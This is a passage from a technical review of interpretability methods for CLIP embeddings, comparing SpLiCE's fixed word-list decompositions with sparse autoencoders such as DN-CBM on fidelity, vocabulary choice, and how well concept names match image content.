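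Papadimitriou and colleagues subtract the average of the whole dataset when they calculate R², so a method that always returns that average gets an R² of zero. But the dataset includes both images and captions, and the gap between them counts as variance. Bhalla and colleagues give an average cosine of 0.3 within each group and zero between groups. With those figures, an equal mixture of images and captions has a total variance of 0.85, of which 0.7 is within the groups. A method that only told images from captions would then get an R² of about 0.18. The choice of baseline affects the level of the curves more than the ranking of the methods.

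Zaigrajew and colleagues report very high fidelity for their Matryoshka autoencoders, including a cosine of 0.997 for the sparser version with 6,144 latents. They subtract the average embedding before training and measure fidelity on the centered embeddings, so the average doesn't raise their cosines. The table below gives the number of active latents, calculated from the share of zero latents they report. Its last column shows how often an ImageNet classifier gave the same answer for the rebuilt embedding as for the original.

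| Autoencoder | Active latents per image | Variance unexplained | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 307 | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 614 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, sparser | 1,051 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, less sparse | 1,548 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 2,157 | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 2,746 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The TopK autoencoders have more active latents than k allows, which suggests the researchers lifted the limit for this test. The autoencoders in all the other rows have more active latents than the 768 numbers in the original embedding, so near-perfect reconstruction is no more surprising than SpLiCE's recovery with 512 words.

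The share of zeros also makes large dictionaries look sparser than they are. Doubling the sparser Matryoshka autoencoder to 12,288 latents raised the share from 82.9% to 88.4%, even though the number of active latents rose from about 1,050 to 1,430.

Fidelity also depends on the training data. The less sparse Matryoshka autoencoder, trained on images, left 0.2% of the variance unexplained for images but 2.6% for captions. A version trained on captions left 0.1% unexplained for captions and 1.5% for images.

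Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, compared SpLiCE with a dictionary learned without an autoencoder. They used singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to find the k directions that capture most of the embeddings, then rotated these directions so that each image depends mainly on a few of them. At similar numbers of concepts, their reconstructions had much higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's did.

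However, the two methods count concepts differently. Zhao and colleagues count every atom in the dictionary, k in total, and an image can have a positive or negative weight on each. SpLiCE counts only those of its 15,000 words that have a positive weight for a given image. Zhao and colleagues' rotation doesn't affect fidelity because it only changes the axes of the same k-dimensional space, so their high cosines are those of ordinary singular value decomposition. Both methods' scores include the average embedding, but Zhao and colleagues use one of their k directions mostly to represent it, while SpLiCE doesn't count it as one of its words.

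Zhao and colleagues also tested zero-shot accuracy after rebuilding embeddings from 50 directions. Accuracy rose slightly on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, from 84.8% to 85.5%. But it fell from 81.2% to 78.1% for recognizing hair color in photographs of faces, and from 6.2% to 3.8% for telling apart 182 kinds of animal.

They add a theorem that a fixed vocabulary must cause reconstruction errors. Suppose the embeddings are exact sums of k true concepts, the columns of C*. If no linear combinations of the word embeddings come closer to C* than a distance δ, the total error is at least δ times a number that depends on how much the weakest concept varies. The theorem is correct, but SpLiCE's full list of 15,000 words almost certainly spans the whole space, which makes both δ and the guaranteed error zero. SpLiCE's actual errors arise because it allows only a few positive weights, a restriction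 that the theorem doesn't include.

### DN-CBM's accuracy

Rao and colleagues tested DN-CBM with probes trained on the latents. They compared it with a linear probe on the original embeddings, with zero-shot classification, and with earlier concept bottleneck models, including LF-CBM and CDM. The results for the larger of the two CLIP models in their main comparison were:

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
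|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on CLIP | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.6% | 41.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| LF-CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| CDM | 79.3% | 52.6% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| DN-CBM | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |

DN-CBM came within one percentage point of the linear probe on all four datasets. With the smaller ResNet-50 model, it scored 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for the probe, but was 2.8 points below the probe on CIFAR100. It also beat most of the earlier models, even though they use concepts chosen for each dataset.

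DN-CBM's accuracy can't be compared directly with SpLiCE's zero-shot accuracy, because DN-CBM trains a probe on labeled images. That training lets it beat zero-shot CLIP by 10.9 points on ImageNet, while a perfect reconstruction of the embedding would only match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. The probe also never uses the rebuilt embedding, so it can do well even if the decoder loses much of the original. The fair comparison for DN-CBM is with a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings, and for SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings it is with zero-shot CLIP.

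In the GRACE experiments, the two kinds of test ranked SpLiCE and GRACE in opposite orders. Peirone and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the general activity in a video, such as cooking, from the concept weights alone. SpLiCE's weights gave an average precision of 86.1, compared with 73.3 or less for GRACE's, although SpLiCE's classifiers used 633 words and GRACE's used about 28. After reconstruction, however, GRACE was more faithful on both video tasks.

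### Noise or missing content

Bhalla and colleagues attribute SpLiCE's combination of low cosine similarity and high accuracy to the residual being meaningless "noise". Alternatively, the residual may also contain visual content that the word list has no short name for.

A method can achieve high accuracy and still lose information, because classification uses only part of the embedding. CIFAR100 predictions depend only on the differences between 100 class embeddings, which span at most 99 of the 512 dimensions. Anything in the residual that is perpendicular to these differences doesn't affect the predictions, whether it is noise or a detailed record of the background.

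Retrieval is a better test, since captions mention many things besides the main subject. SpLiCE's rate of correct first matches was 37 to 46% lower than CLIP's, which suggests that the residual it removes is not only noise. On ImageNet, Bhalla and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they added the class names to the word list, so the embeddings contained information about animal species that the original list had missed. In the artificial scenes of Uselis and colleagues, information about which attribute belonged to which object also remained after the separate concepts were removed.

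Completely random variation would be hard to rebuild from a few latents, but autoencoders in the CEDAR experiments explained 75% of the variance with 4 to 27 active latents. This suggests that most of the variation in CLIP's embeddings follows recurring patterns. The result is compatible with the view of Bhalla and colleagues, because what they call "noise" includes lighting and camera angle, which also recur. But the line between meaning and noise is hard to draw even in their own results, where SpLiCE describes pictures with the photographic terms "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

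Some of the residual may come from concepts that the word list already includes. An image embedding can represent "green" in a slightly different direction from the word's embedding, and the difference ends up in the residual. Better atoms for the same concepts would recover this part, while a longer list might not.

The claim that the residual is only noise is therefore probably wrong, but the studies don't show how much of it has meaning. A direct test would be to train classifiers on the residuals of ordinary photographs and try to match the residuals with captions. A statistical test by Zhao and colleagues checks whether embeddings favor particular directions by comparing them with randomly rotated copies. It found clear structure in ImageNet embeddings and none in the embeddings of random pixels. The same test could show whether SpLiCE's residuals are structured, but not whether the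 structure means anything to people.

### What a matched comparison would need

A fair comparison would run SpLiCE and an autoencoder on the same CLIP model and images, subtract the same average, and allow the same numbers of active atoms, such as 10, 30 and 64. It would measure R² and cosine before adding the average back, and zero-shot accuracy, faithfulness and retrieval afterward. Probes would have to use each method's coefficients, and random atoms and the empty decomposition would serve as baselines. Running SpLiCE's solver on the autoencoder's atoms would separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the encoder.

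There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for CLIP's image embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with FISTA comes close, since it keeps the objective and the dictionary size fixed, but it doesn't include an autoencoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compares several autoencoders on centered CLIP embeddings, most of them with 64 active latents. A word list would be a good addition to that comparison.

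*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) tests SpLiCE and autoencoders on the same embeddings, but these represent geographic locations. It also holds SpLiCE to a more lenient standard, treating a cosine well above zero as reasonable because perfect recovery isn't the goal.

By a rough estimate, learned atoms keep more of a CLIP embedding than words from a fixed list do. If ten words do about as well as ten random atoms, SpLiCE leaves around 74% of the variance unexplained, while the autoencoders in the CEDAR experiments left 25% with 4 to 27 latents. The CLIP models and images were different, but the gap is so large that it would probably remain if both methods were tested on the same model and images.

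## What the choice of words allows one to find

SpLiCE and DN-CBM both depend on a word list. A word missing from the list changes the coefficients and the rebuilt embedding in SpLiCE, but only the labels that people read in DN-CBM.

### Deleting "tiger" from the list

In the earlier two-word example, "tiger" is at (1, 0), "animal" is at (0.8, 0.6) and the image is at (0.9968, 0.08). With λ at 0.25, SpLiCE describes the image with "tiger" alone. Removing "tiger" from the list leaves only "animal", whose dot product with the image is 0.845. Subtracting λ gives a coefficient of 0.595. The cosine between the image and its reconstruction falls from 0.997 to 0.845, so the unexplained share of the squared length rises from under 1% to 29%.

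A dictionary learned from many pictures of tigers might contain an atom at (0.98, 0.199). Its cosine is 0.98 with "tiger" and 0.90 with "animal", so DN-CBM's rule names it "tiger". After the deletion the name becomes "animal", but the latent responds to the same images as strongly as before.

| Word list | Fixed vocabulary | Learned atom |
|---|---|---|
| With "tiger" | "tiger" 0.747, "animal" 0; cosine 0.997 | Named "tiger"; cosine 0.993 |
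| Without "tiger" | "animal" 0.595; cosine 0.845 | Named "animal"; cosine 0.993 |

After the deletion, a reader sees the word "animal" with either method, but a classifier trained on the coefficients can still use the learned latent to tell tigers from other animals.

SpLiCE's residual can be used to look for missing words, since a new word gets a positive weight only if its dot product with the residual is greater than λ. Here the residual after the deletion is (0.520, −0.277), and its dot product with "tiger" is 0.520, about twice λ. Someone could check thousands of candidate words this way without running the solver again, but the check can only find words that are among the candidates.

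*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a different test, which erases all of a vocabulary's concepts and counts the images for which the model's prediction stays the same. If there are too many, the vocabulary is missing too much. The test would be too lenient for SpLiCE's full dictionary, because erasing every word leaves only the average embedding, no matter which words the dictionary contains.

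### How much the list matters to a fixed decomposition

Many ImageNet classes are animal species that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". This helps explain why accuracy rose when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to SpLiCE's list. But some of the gain comes from the test itself, which compares the rebuilt embedding with texts that are almost the same as the names just added. Adding class names also ties the list to one task, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

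Shorter terms can partly replace a name missing from the word list. SpLiCE describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which Bhalla and colleagues consider a perfect description of a black retriever with poodle-like fur. A reader who doesn't know the breed could just as well imagine a poodle next to a black retriever.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a different model, which uses a fixed list of 15,000 general concepts, on a set of bird photographs called CUB. The model identified 36.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. The paper suggests that the list may lack some of the attributes that separate similar species.

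For everyday images, the source of the captions seems to matter little. Bhalla and colleagues made a second word list from MSCOCO captions and compared it with the LAION list on CIFAR100, using the 10,000 and the 5,000 most common words from each. The two longer lists performed almost identically. The shorter lists gave lower zero-shot accuracy but the same cosine similarity, which is a poor measure here because random atoms often score as well. CIFAR100 also consists mostly of familiar animals and objects, so almost any list of common words will cover it.

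Peirone and colleagues compared two lists for GRACE, one of 18,490 concepts from ImageNet captions and one of 15,000 from LAION, and concluded that GRACE is robust to the choice. Accuracy, like faithfulness, depended on the list mainly for flowers, where it was 32.1% with the ImageNet list and 25.1% with the LAION list, a drop of more than a fifth. A version of GRACE that also learned from captions scored just under 29% on flowers with either list.

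The evidence on lists written by language models is mixed. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced SpLiCE's list with one a language model had written for earlier work, accuracy and cosine similarity on CIFAR100 both fell significantly. The list's length may have contributed, since IP-OMP's lists, for example, were much shorter than SpLiCE's.

Peirone and colleagues got better results by asking GPT-5.4, a language model, for an exhaustive list of concepts that could appear in videos of human activities. They tested GRACE with this list and several others. In one task it had to choose which of five clips matched a text, and in another they compared its weights with the human ratings of video similarity:

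| Source of the list | Terms | Correct clip chosen | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verbs and nouns in the captions | 2,139 | 82.1% | 0.56 |
| Verbs and nouns, with related terms merged | 700 | 81.4% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 414 | 80.3% | 0.52 |
| Full list, lightly pruned | 343 | – | 0.51 |
| Full list, heavily pruned | 79 | – | 0.42 |

The GPT-5.4 list did about as well as the longer merged list, which came from human annotators. This doesn't directly contradict the SpLiCE result, because GRACE trains a gate and a rotation that may compensate for a weak list, while SpLiCE uses the words as they are.

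The merged list replaces "brush", "mop", "scrub" and similar verbs with "clean", which repeats the "tiger" deletion on real data. Merging hardly affected which clips were chosen, but the weights agreed less well with human ratings. A word list can therefore be good enough for a task but too coarse to describe what is in a video.

The words that SpLiCE selects are mostly nouns. Bhalla and colleagues sorted them by part of speech for several datasets and found that verbs and adjectives appeared less often and with smaller weights. They conclude that both CLIP and the decompositions focus on objects, and suggest that a noun often includes what other words would add, as "lemon" covers "yellow" and "fruit". SpLiCE's penalty encourages choosing a single noun in such cases, because one well-fitting word usually needs less total weight than two partial ones. But the word list comes from captions,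 which probably contain more nouns than verbs or adjectives, and this may explain some of the pattern.

### Whether a longer list helps

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) compares much longer word lists. Its method, SITH, describes CLIP's weights instead of its image embeddings. SITH uses singular value decomposition to find the main output directions of each attention head, a component that passes information between parts of an image. It then describes each direction as a sparse, nonnegative sum of concept embeddings, after centering them as SpLiCE does.

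| List | Concepts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | 3,498 | Image descriptions written by ChatGPT |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | Common words and two-word phrases from LAION captions |
| WordNet | 153,000 | Entries from a database of English words |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | Entries from a multilingual database of general knowledge |

ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions with 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts per direction, with all three selection methods the researchers used. They also criticize two steps in how SpLiCE's list was built. Removing near-duplicates can erase distinctions, such as "cherry red" versus "scarlet red". Filtering out unsafe words leaves no names for CLIP's nudity and violence directions, which someone auditing the model may want to find. The objection to the filter is stronger, because there is a reason to remove near-synonyms, which compete for weight and make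 descriptions less stable, whereas filtering out a category prevents it from appearing in any description.

ConceptNet's advantage in reconstruction is harder to interpret, because a longer list would fit better even if its entries meant nothing. A sum of ten atoms from a list of random directions in 768 dimensions would reach a cosine of roughly 0.43 if the list had 15,000 entries and 0.52 if it had 1.35 million. A comparison with random lists of the same lengths would show how much of the advantage comes from ConceptNet's words.

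A huge word list doesn't guarantee a simple description either. For one direction, SITH selected "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A person can see that the direction relates to pairs, but none of the five entries names that idea by itself.

Adding a word also helps only if CLIP can match it to images. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) reviews evidence that CLIP retrieves images less accurately for concepts that are rare in its training data. In one earlier study, the correct image came first a fifth as often for conceptual queries as for queries worded like captions. The most general concepts, near the top of WordNet's hierarchy, were the hardest. This is a problem for both ways of dealing with a gap in the list, because a general word such as "animal" may match images poorly, and the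 specialist term that would fill the gap may be too rare in CLIP's training data.

### Renaming learned latents

Rao and colleagues tested how DN-CBM's names depend on the list by adding and removing words. They chose pairs of latents that shared a name but responded to visibly different images:

| Latent's images | Original name | After adding finer terms | After removing the original name |
|---|---|---|---|
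| Arch bridges | "bridge" | "arch bridge" | "prague" |
| Suspension bridges | "bridge" | "suspension bridge" | "lisbon" |
| Christmas trees | "tree" | "christmas tree" | "ornaments" |
| Trees in fields | "tree" | "tree in field" | "branches" |

The autoencoder had separated the two kinds of bridge before anyone supplied words for them. This is good evidence that a learned dictionary can contain distinctions that its word list lacks, although four selected latents don't show how often this happens. The replacement names make sense to someone who knows the images, since Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a suspension bridge. But a user who saw only "prague" would probably think that the latent responds to a city.

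A longer list doesn't always prevent such names. Qin and colleagues used 98,619 words to name the units of Sparse CLIP, but the top words for the "British" unit were still mostly city names, although its pictures also show money and food. They saw the same pattern for many other places.

Strict matching rules avoid some bad names by leaving latents unnamed. Zaigrajew and colleagues verified over 120 concepts in autoencoders with thousands of latents. The remaining latents may still respond to something recognizable that no word on the list matched closely or distinctively enough.

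Changing the word list can't add a concept that the autoencoder never learned. In a test on land and water birds, Rao and colleagues limited DN-CBM's classifier to five latents for each class. The latents about birds were "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" for land birds, and "gull" and "ducks" for water birds. The researchers attribute this coarseness to both the word list and the autoencoder's training images. New words could fix the coarseness that comes from the list, but fixing the rest would require training the autoencoder again.

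### Unexpected findings from a fixed list

Users of a word list written in advance can still find something they didn't expect if the list is broad enough. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the images in CIFAR100's "woman" and "man" classes and found "bra" and "swimwear" among the ten most common words for women. The only clothing words in the top 50 for men were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers also looked through the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. Nobody had added "swimwear" to the list with this dataset in mind, and a list of typical features of men and women might have left it out.

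Other findings concerned backgrounds. SpLiCE often gave "lilac flowers" a positive weight for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the monarch pictures in ImageNet's validation set do show purple flowers. In Waterbirds, whose training images mostly show land birds on land and water birds on water, "bamboo" had the largest average weight of any word for land birds, 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for water birds. In the test images, where the backgrounds are balanced, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.010 and 0.008.

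Bhalla and colleagues also used SpLiCE to follow changes over time in Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of cars made between 1991 and 2012. The relative weights of "convertible" and "yellow" generally rose and fell with each year's actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars, including a rise in brightly colored sports cars in the early 2000s. The weights have no meaningful unit, so they show trends rather than percentages. This evidence differs from the swimwear finding because the researchers compared the weights of two chosen words with known facts about the cars.

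A surprising word may also mean that a better one is missing from the list. In a decomposition by Peirone and colleagues, the strongest concept for ImageNet's rickshaws was "tokyo", followed by "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery". They interpret "tokyo" as a link between the object and a place, like "chile" and "indonesia" for volcanoes. But "volcano" is the top concept for volcanoes, while "rickshaw" isn't among the concepts shown for rickshaws, perhaps because it wasn't on the list. "Tokyo" would then be a substitute, much as "prague" was for arch bridges. Adding "rickshaw" and repeating the decomposition would help distinguish a real association from a gap in the list.

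### Findings without a word list

*ConceptScope* (2025) looks for biases in datasets without choosing concepts in advance. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of image patches and interprets each latent using the images and image regions that activate it most. This can reveal a pattern that has no short name, although someone still has to describe what the images share.

A language model can write that description. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a model that accepts images labels the latents of a CLIP autoencoder, so the labels don't have to come from a fixed list. In another step, language models are prompted to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help distinguish the classes and don't describe things like the background. This is sensible for building a classifier, but it would probably discard "lilac flowers" and "bamboo", which were the useful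 findings for someone checking a dataset.

Some differences between latents are hard to express in a label. *Beyond Semantics* gives the example of a latent called "dog", which could respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur. Adding more words for dogs to the list would not reveal this difference. To tell such cases apart, the researchers shift the crop of an image by one patch and measure how far the latent's activity moves across the part that both crops share. Latents whose activity stays in place mainly carry local detail, while those whose activity moves carry more information about the whole scene.

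The closest test of scientific discovery comes from biology. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the representations of general vision models without telling them which traits to look for. The autoencoders recovered detailed features of fish anatomy. For *Heliconius* butterflies, the researchers ranked the latents with a statistical test and found features that biologists use to tell apart subspecies that mimic one another. Specialists already knew these traits, so the experiments show rediscovery. Beattie and colleagues leave the search for unknown traits to future work. A trait that nobody had described would not be in any word list, and a biologist would have to recognize it from the images.

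## Whether a name says what is in the image

A reader who sees an atom named "animal" may assume that its direction has to do with animals, and that its coefficient is positive when the image shows an animal and zero when it doesn't. The first assumption is true of SpLiCE by construction, but for DN-CBM someone has to check it for each latent. Neither method guarantees the second, so a description can omit a word that fits the image or include one that doesn't.

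### SpLiCE's words on labeled images

Zhou and Gerych measured both kinds of error when they compared SpLiCE with ConceptBasis, their method for making concept directions overlap less. They tested on 3,982 images of 278 kinds of object from THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Gemma labeled which of the 256 concepts applied to the object in each image. SpLiCE's list of 10,000 single words contained 174 of the concept names, so for those concepts Zhou and Gerych could compare the exact word's coefficient with Gemma's labels.

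Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows averages over the 174 concepts:

| Score used for each concept | Image embeddings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from differences between averages | SigLIP 2, adapters trained on captions only | 0.907 |
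| Direction from partial effects | SigLIP 2, adapters also trained at combining attributes | 0.900 |
| Direction from partial effects | SigLIP 2, ConceptBasis adapters | 0.868 |
| SpLiCE's coefficient | OpenCLIP | 0.536 |

SpLiCE did only slightly better than guessing. With λ at 0.25, it selected 13.5 words per image, but the exact word for a concept had a coefficient of zero in 92.7% of the images that showed the concept. For 41 of the 174 concepts, the coefficient was zero in every image that showed the concept.

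These zeros explain nearly all of the low score. Suppose a word is active in 7.3% of the images with the concept and in none of the images without it. Its AUROC is then

0.073 + 0.5 × 0.927 = 0.5365

The measured figure is so close to this limit that the words can have been active in at most about 0.3% of the images without the concept. SpLiCE therefore often missed a concept that was present, but rarely gave one of these words to an image that Gemma had labeled as not fitting it. This is partly because SpLiCE selects an average of only 13.5 words out of 10,000, so the average word is active in only 0.14% of images. Even so, the words were at least 25 times as likely to be active when the concept was present as when it was absent. A positive coefficient is thus fairly good evidence that a concept is present, but a zero is very weak evidence that it is absent.

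### Why a fitting word gets a zero

Zhou and Gerych give four examples of what SpLiCE selected instead:

| Photograph | Word with a zero coefficient | Words with large coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Tortilla | "edible" | "tortilla", "recipe", "pancakes" |
| Stereo | "electronic" | "stereo", "radio", "cassette" |
| Strawberry | "fruit" | "strawberry", "nutritional", "produce" |
| Tiger | "animal" | "tiger", "snowy", "threatened", "wildlife" |

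The last row repeats the invented example of "tiger" and "animal" with a real photograph. As in that example, "tiger" already accounts for most of what the two words share. General words are especially likely to be left out, since a more specific word often fits the image better.

The test scored SpLiCE on general words like "fruit" but not on words like "strawberry", because Gemma's instructions for proposing concepts for the list excluded the name of the object and any property specific to one kind of object. SpLiCE selected the object's name in all four examples, so it would probably have done better on names of objects.

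SpLiCE also used too few words to mention everything. Gemma answered yes to an average of 22.5 of the 256 concepts for each training image, while SpLiCE's whole description had only 13.5 words. When Gemma listed properties freely, it gave only 8.2 per image, so its short descriptions also left out much that is true.

When Gemma labelled the images, it saw the object's name as well as the picture, so it could answer partly from general knowledge. It also judged only the object, so a metal fork on a wooden table counts as "not wooden", although CLIP embeds the whole picture. Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that the labels may contain errors. But directions fitted to labels for other kinds of object predicted the test labels with an AUROC of 0.907, so the labels can't be mostly noise.

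The comparison with 0.907 is still unfair to SpLiCE. The directions that scored 0.907 came from 18,211 images labeled by Gemma, so they could reflect patterns specific to Gemma's labeling, and they used a different image encoder. SpLiCE used no labels. A better baseline would be the dot product between OpenCLIP's embeddings of the image and the word. The difference between that score and SpLiCE's would show how much making the description sparse changes the score.

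A high AUROC also doesn't prove that a direction stands for its concept alone. Zhou and Gerych think that differences between averages beat ConceptBasis because they also pick up other concepts that often occur with the named one.

One can reply that SpLiCE was never meant to be a set of detectors. Its objective rewards a close reconstruction from little total weight, and no term in it ties a coefficient to the presence of a particular thing. Zhou and Gerych make the same point in explaining the result. The rebuilt embedding also often still contains the missing information. In the invented example, the sum consists of "tiger" alone, but it has a cosine of 0.8 with "animal". Someone looking for animals could compare "animal" with the rebuilt embedding and ignore the word's coefficient.

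This defense of SpLiCE is good for descriptions of single pictures but weaker for summaries of whole datasets, which Bhalla and colleagues also produce, by adding up coefficients. Their finding about "swimwear" is sound because it rests on positive coefficients and they looked at the pictures. But a collection of tigers, zebras and other recognizable species could easily get less weight on "animal" than a collection of animals that CLIP can't identify. Average coefficients can therefore differ between datasets because the competing words differ.

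### What people thought of SpLiCE's words

The evidence from human readers is more favorable. Bhalla and colleagues compared their method with IP-OMP and with LF-CBM, a concept bottleneck model whose concepts come from a language model. They showed people 20 random ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly, each with explanations from two methods that listed the six most important concepts. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated how relevant the concepts were to the image, how relevant they were to the prediction, and how informative they were.

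SpLiCE's explanations scored significantly higher than those of both other methods for relevance to the image and for informativeness. Bhalla and colleagues also describe them as more relevant to the prediction, but don't claim that this difference is statistically significant. SpLiCE used no class labels to find its concepts and involved no classifier training.

The study is consistent with the THINGS result because the two tests penalize different errors. A person who reads "tiger", "snowy" and "wildlife" next to a picture of a tiger will notice a wrong word but is unlikely to object that "animal" is missing. The study also used only images that CLIP classified correctly, which excludes those where SpLiCE's words are most likely to be wrong.

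Bhalla and colleagues' comparison with human captions is similarly forgiving. They took the captions that people had written for MSCOCO images, removed words such as "the" and "of", and embedded the remaining words with CLIP. They then computed the Hausdorff distance between these embeddings and those of the words SpLiCE had selected. For two sets A and B, this distance is usually defined as

max( max over a of min over b of d(a, b), max over b of min over a of d(a, b) )

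The measure matches each word to its nearest neighbor in the other set, and the worst match determines the score. If the caption contains "animal" and SpLiCE gives "tiger", the distance is small, so the substitution has little effect on the score. But one odd word on either side can spoil the score of an otherwise good description. Because the distances come from CLIP, the measure also can't reveal cases in which CLIP itself fails to distinguish two meanings. These weaknesses matter less for comparing versions of SpLiCE, which is all Bhalla and colleagues used the measure for.

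### Whether DN-CBM's names fit its latents

The names given to learned atoms need testing. Rao and colleagues sorted the 8,192 latents of one autoencoder by the cosine between each latent's atom and its assigned word. They drew five latents at random from the 2,000 with the highest cosines, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the lowest 2,000. For comparison, they added nine of the 1,024 numbers in CLIP's image embedding, which they named with an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect.

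For each latent, participants saw 12 pictures, the four that activated it most in each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the pictures shared a recognizable concept and whether the assigned word described it. If they saw no common concept, they could answer "not applicable" to the second question. Rao and colleagues ran the survey inside their institution and received 22 responses.

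The latents were clearly more consistent than the raw numbers of the embedding, and their names were generally more accurate. Both consistency and accuracy fell as the cosine fell. Latents in the lowest group, about a quarter of the dictionary, did so poorly that Rao and colleagues suspect some of them have no meaning people can recognize. Other latents had consistent pictures but a poor name, possibly because the list had no better word.

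Fifteen latents are too few to estimate how many of the 8,192 names are right. A more basic limit is that the study used each latent's strongest images, which are the ones most likely to match its name. It didn't test whether the name also fits images where the latent has an ordinary coefficient, or whether the latent is inactive when the named thing is present.

In some of Rao and colleagues' own examples, the names of active latents don't match what is in the picture. A latent called "plane" was active for an airport terminal, which they attribute to associations that CLIP has learned and the autoencoder inherits. "Toaster" contributed to the classification of a junkyard, apparently because of a corroded surface, and "alps" and "everest" contributed to the classification of a glacier. They take such cases as evidence that the classifier also relies on what a scene looks like.

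They also ran a small test with labels for each image. SUN Attributes is a set of scene photographs with 102 labeled attributes, which served as the word list for naming. Rao and colleagues dropped latents that matched their attribute poorly or never responded. They merged those with the same name by taking the largest coefficient, then used separate images to set a cutoff for each attribute. The score for an image is the Jaccard index:

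correct attributes / (correct + missed + wrongly predicted)

DN-CBM's latents averaged 18.3%. The cosine between the image embedding and the attribute's text embedding, with cutoffs set the same way, averaged 22.0%. An earlier concept bottleneck model scored 15.7% in a similar test. If an image has ten attributes and a method predicts ten, a score of 18.3% means that about three predictions are correct, and 22.0% means that between three and four are.

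This result fits poorly with the main argument for DN-CBM. Rao and colleagues distrust the dot product between a word and an image because it can't distinguish detection from mere overlap. Yet the dot product detected the labeled attributes slightly better than the latents did. The autoencoder was trained on other images and may lack latents for some of the attributes, so the test doesn't show that the latents' names are wrong. But it also doesn't support the idea that named latents detect attributes better than the words themselves.

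### How many latents pass stricter checks

Zaigrajew and colleagues took SpLiCE's single words as candidate names and counted how many passed their three checks. The table gives the counts for autoencoders with 6,144 latents:

| Autoencoder | Cosine above 0.42, one word per latent | Also twice as good as the second-best word |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 873 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 168 | 134 |
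| Matryoshka, sparser | 237 | 140 |
| Matryoshka, less sparse | 195 | 125 |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 217 | 29 |
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 77 | 8 |

In the sparser Matryoshka autoencoder, the 140 names cover 2.3% of the latents. The share of meaningful latents is probably much higher, because near-synonyms on the list, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", can make a good latent fail the last check. Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that the list has many words with little meaning of their own, and they don't draw a firm conclusion from the low counts.

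Among the TopK and ReLU autoencoders, sparser ones tended to have more accepted names. Zaigrajew and colleagues see this as evidence that sparsity makes latents more specialized. Latents with very strong responses may be an exception. In TopK autoencoders with k at 128 or less, few or none of the latents with coefficients above 15 had an accepted name. The researchers suspect that these latents combine several concepts.

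All three checks compare an atom with words, so a latent can pass without anyone examining an image. The researchers also read the best-matching words by hand and looked at the strongest examples for some latents. One latent named "smile", with a cosine of 0.59, responded most to pictures of smiling people and to captions such as "portrait of a smiling boy". This is good evidence that the name fits, but the researchers did not count how often the latent failed to respond to a smile.

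### Latents that respond only to images or only to captions

The "smile" latent is helpful because it responds to both pictures and text, which makes its name easy to check. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that such latents are the exception. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on a mixture of image and caption embeddings from four models, including CLIP, and gave each latent a modality score:

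average coefficient for images / (average for images + average for captions)

A score of 1 means that the latent responds only to images, 0 only to captions, and 0.5 equally to both. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. When the researchers weighted latents by their average coefficients, almost all the weight was at these extremes, so the latents that contribute most to reconstruction are nearly all specific to images or to captions.

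These latents might only record whether the input is an image or text. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues projected the embeddings onto each atom and measured how well the projection separated images from captions. Many of the most used atoms separated them almost perfectly. But a substantial number did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so those atoms are nearly perpendicular to the difference between image and caption embeddings.

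An autoencoder keeps only the values that are large enough, so a latent can respond to only one kind of input even when its direction is almost neutral between images and captions. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is 0.5 for every image and −0.5 for every caption, and the second coordinate is the amount of "dog", spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A latent computes its value with the direction (0.1, 0.995), which is almost perpendicular to the first coordinate. Its values run from 0.05 to 1.045 for images and from −0.05 to 0.945 for captions. These ranges overlap so much that the best cutoff tells images from captions with only 55% accuracy.

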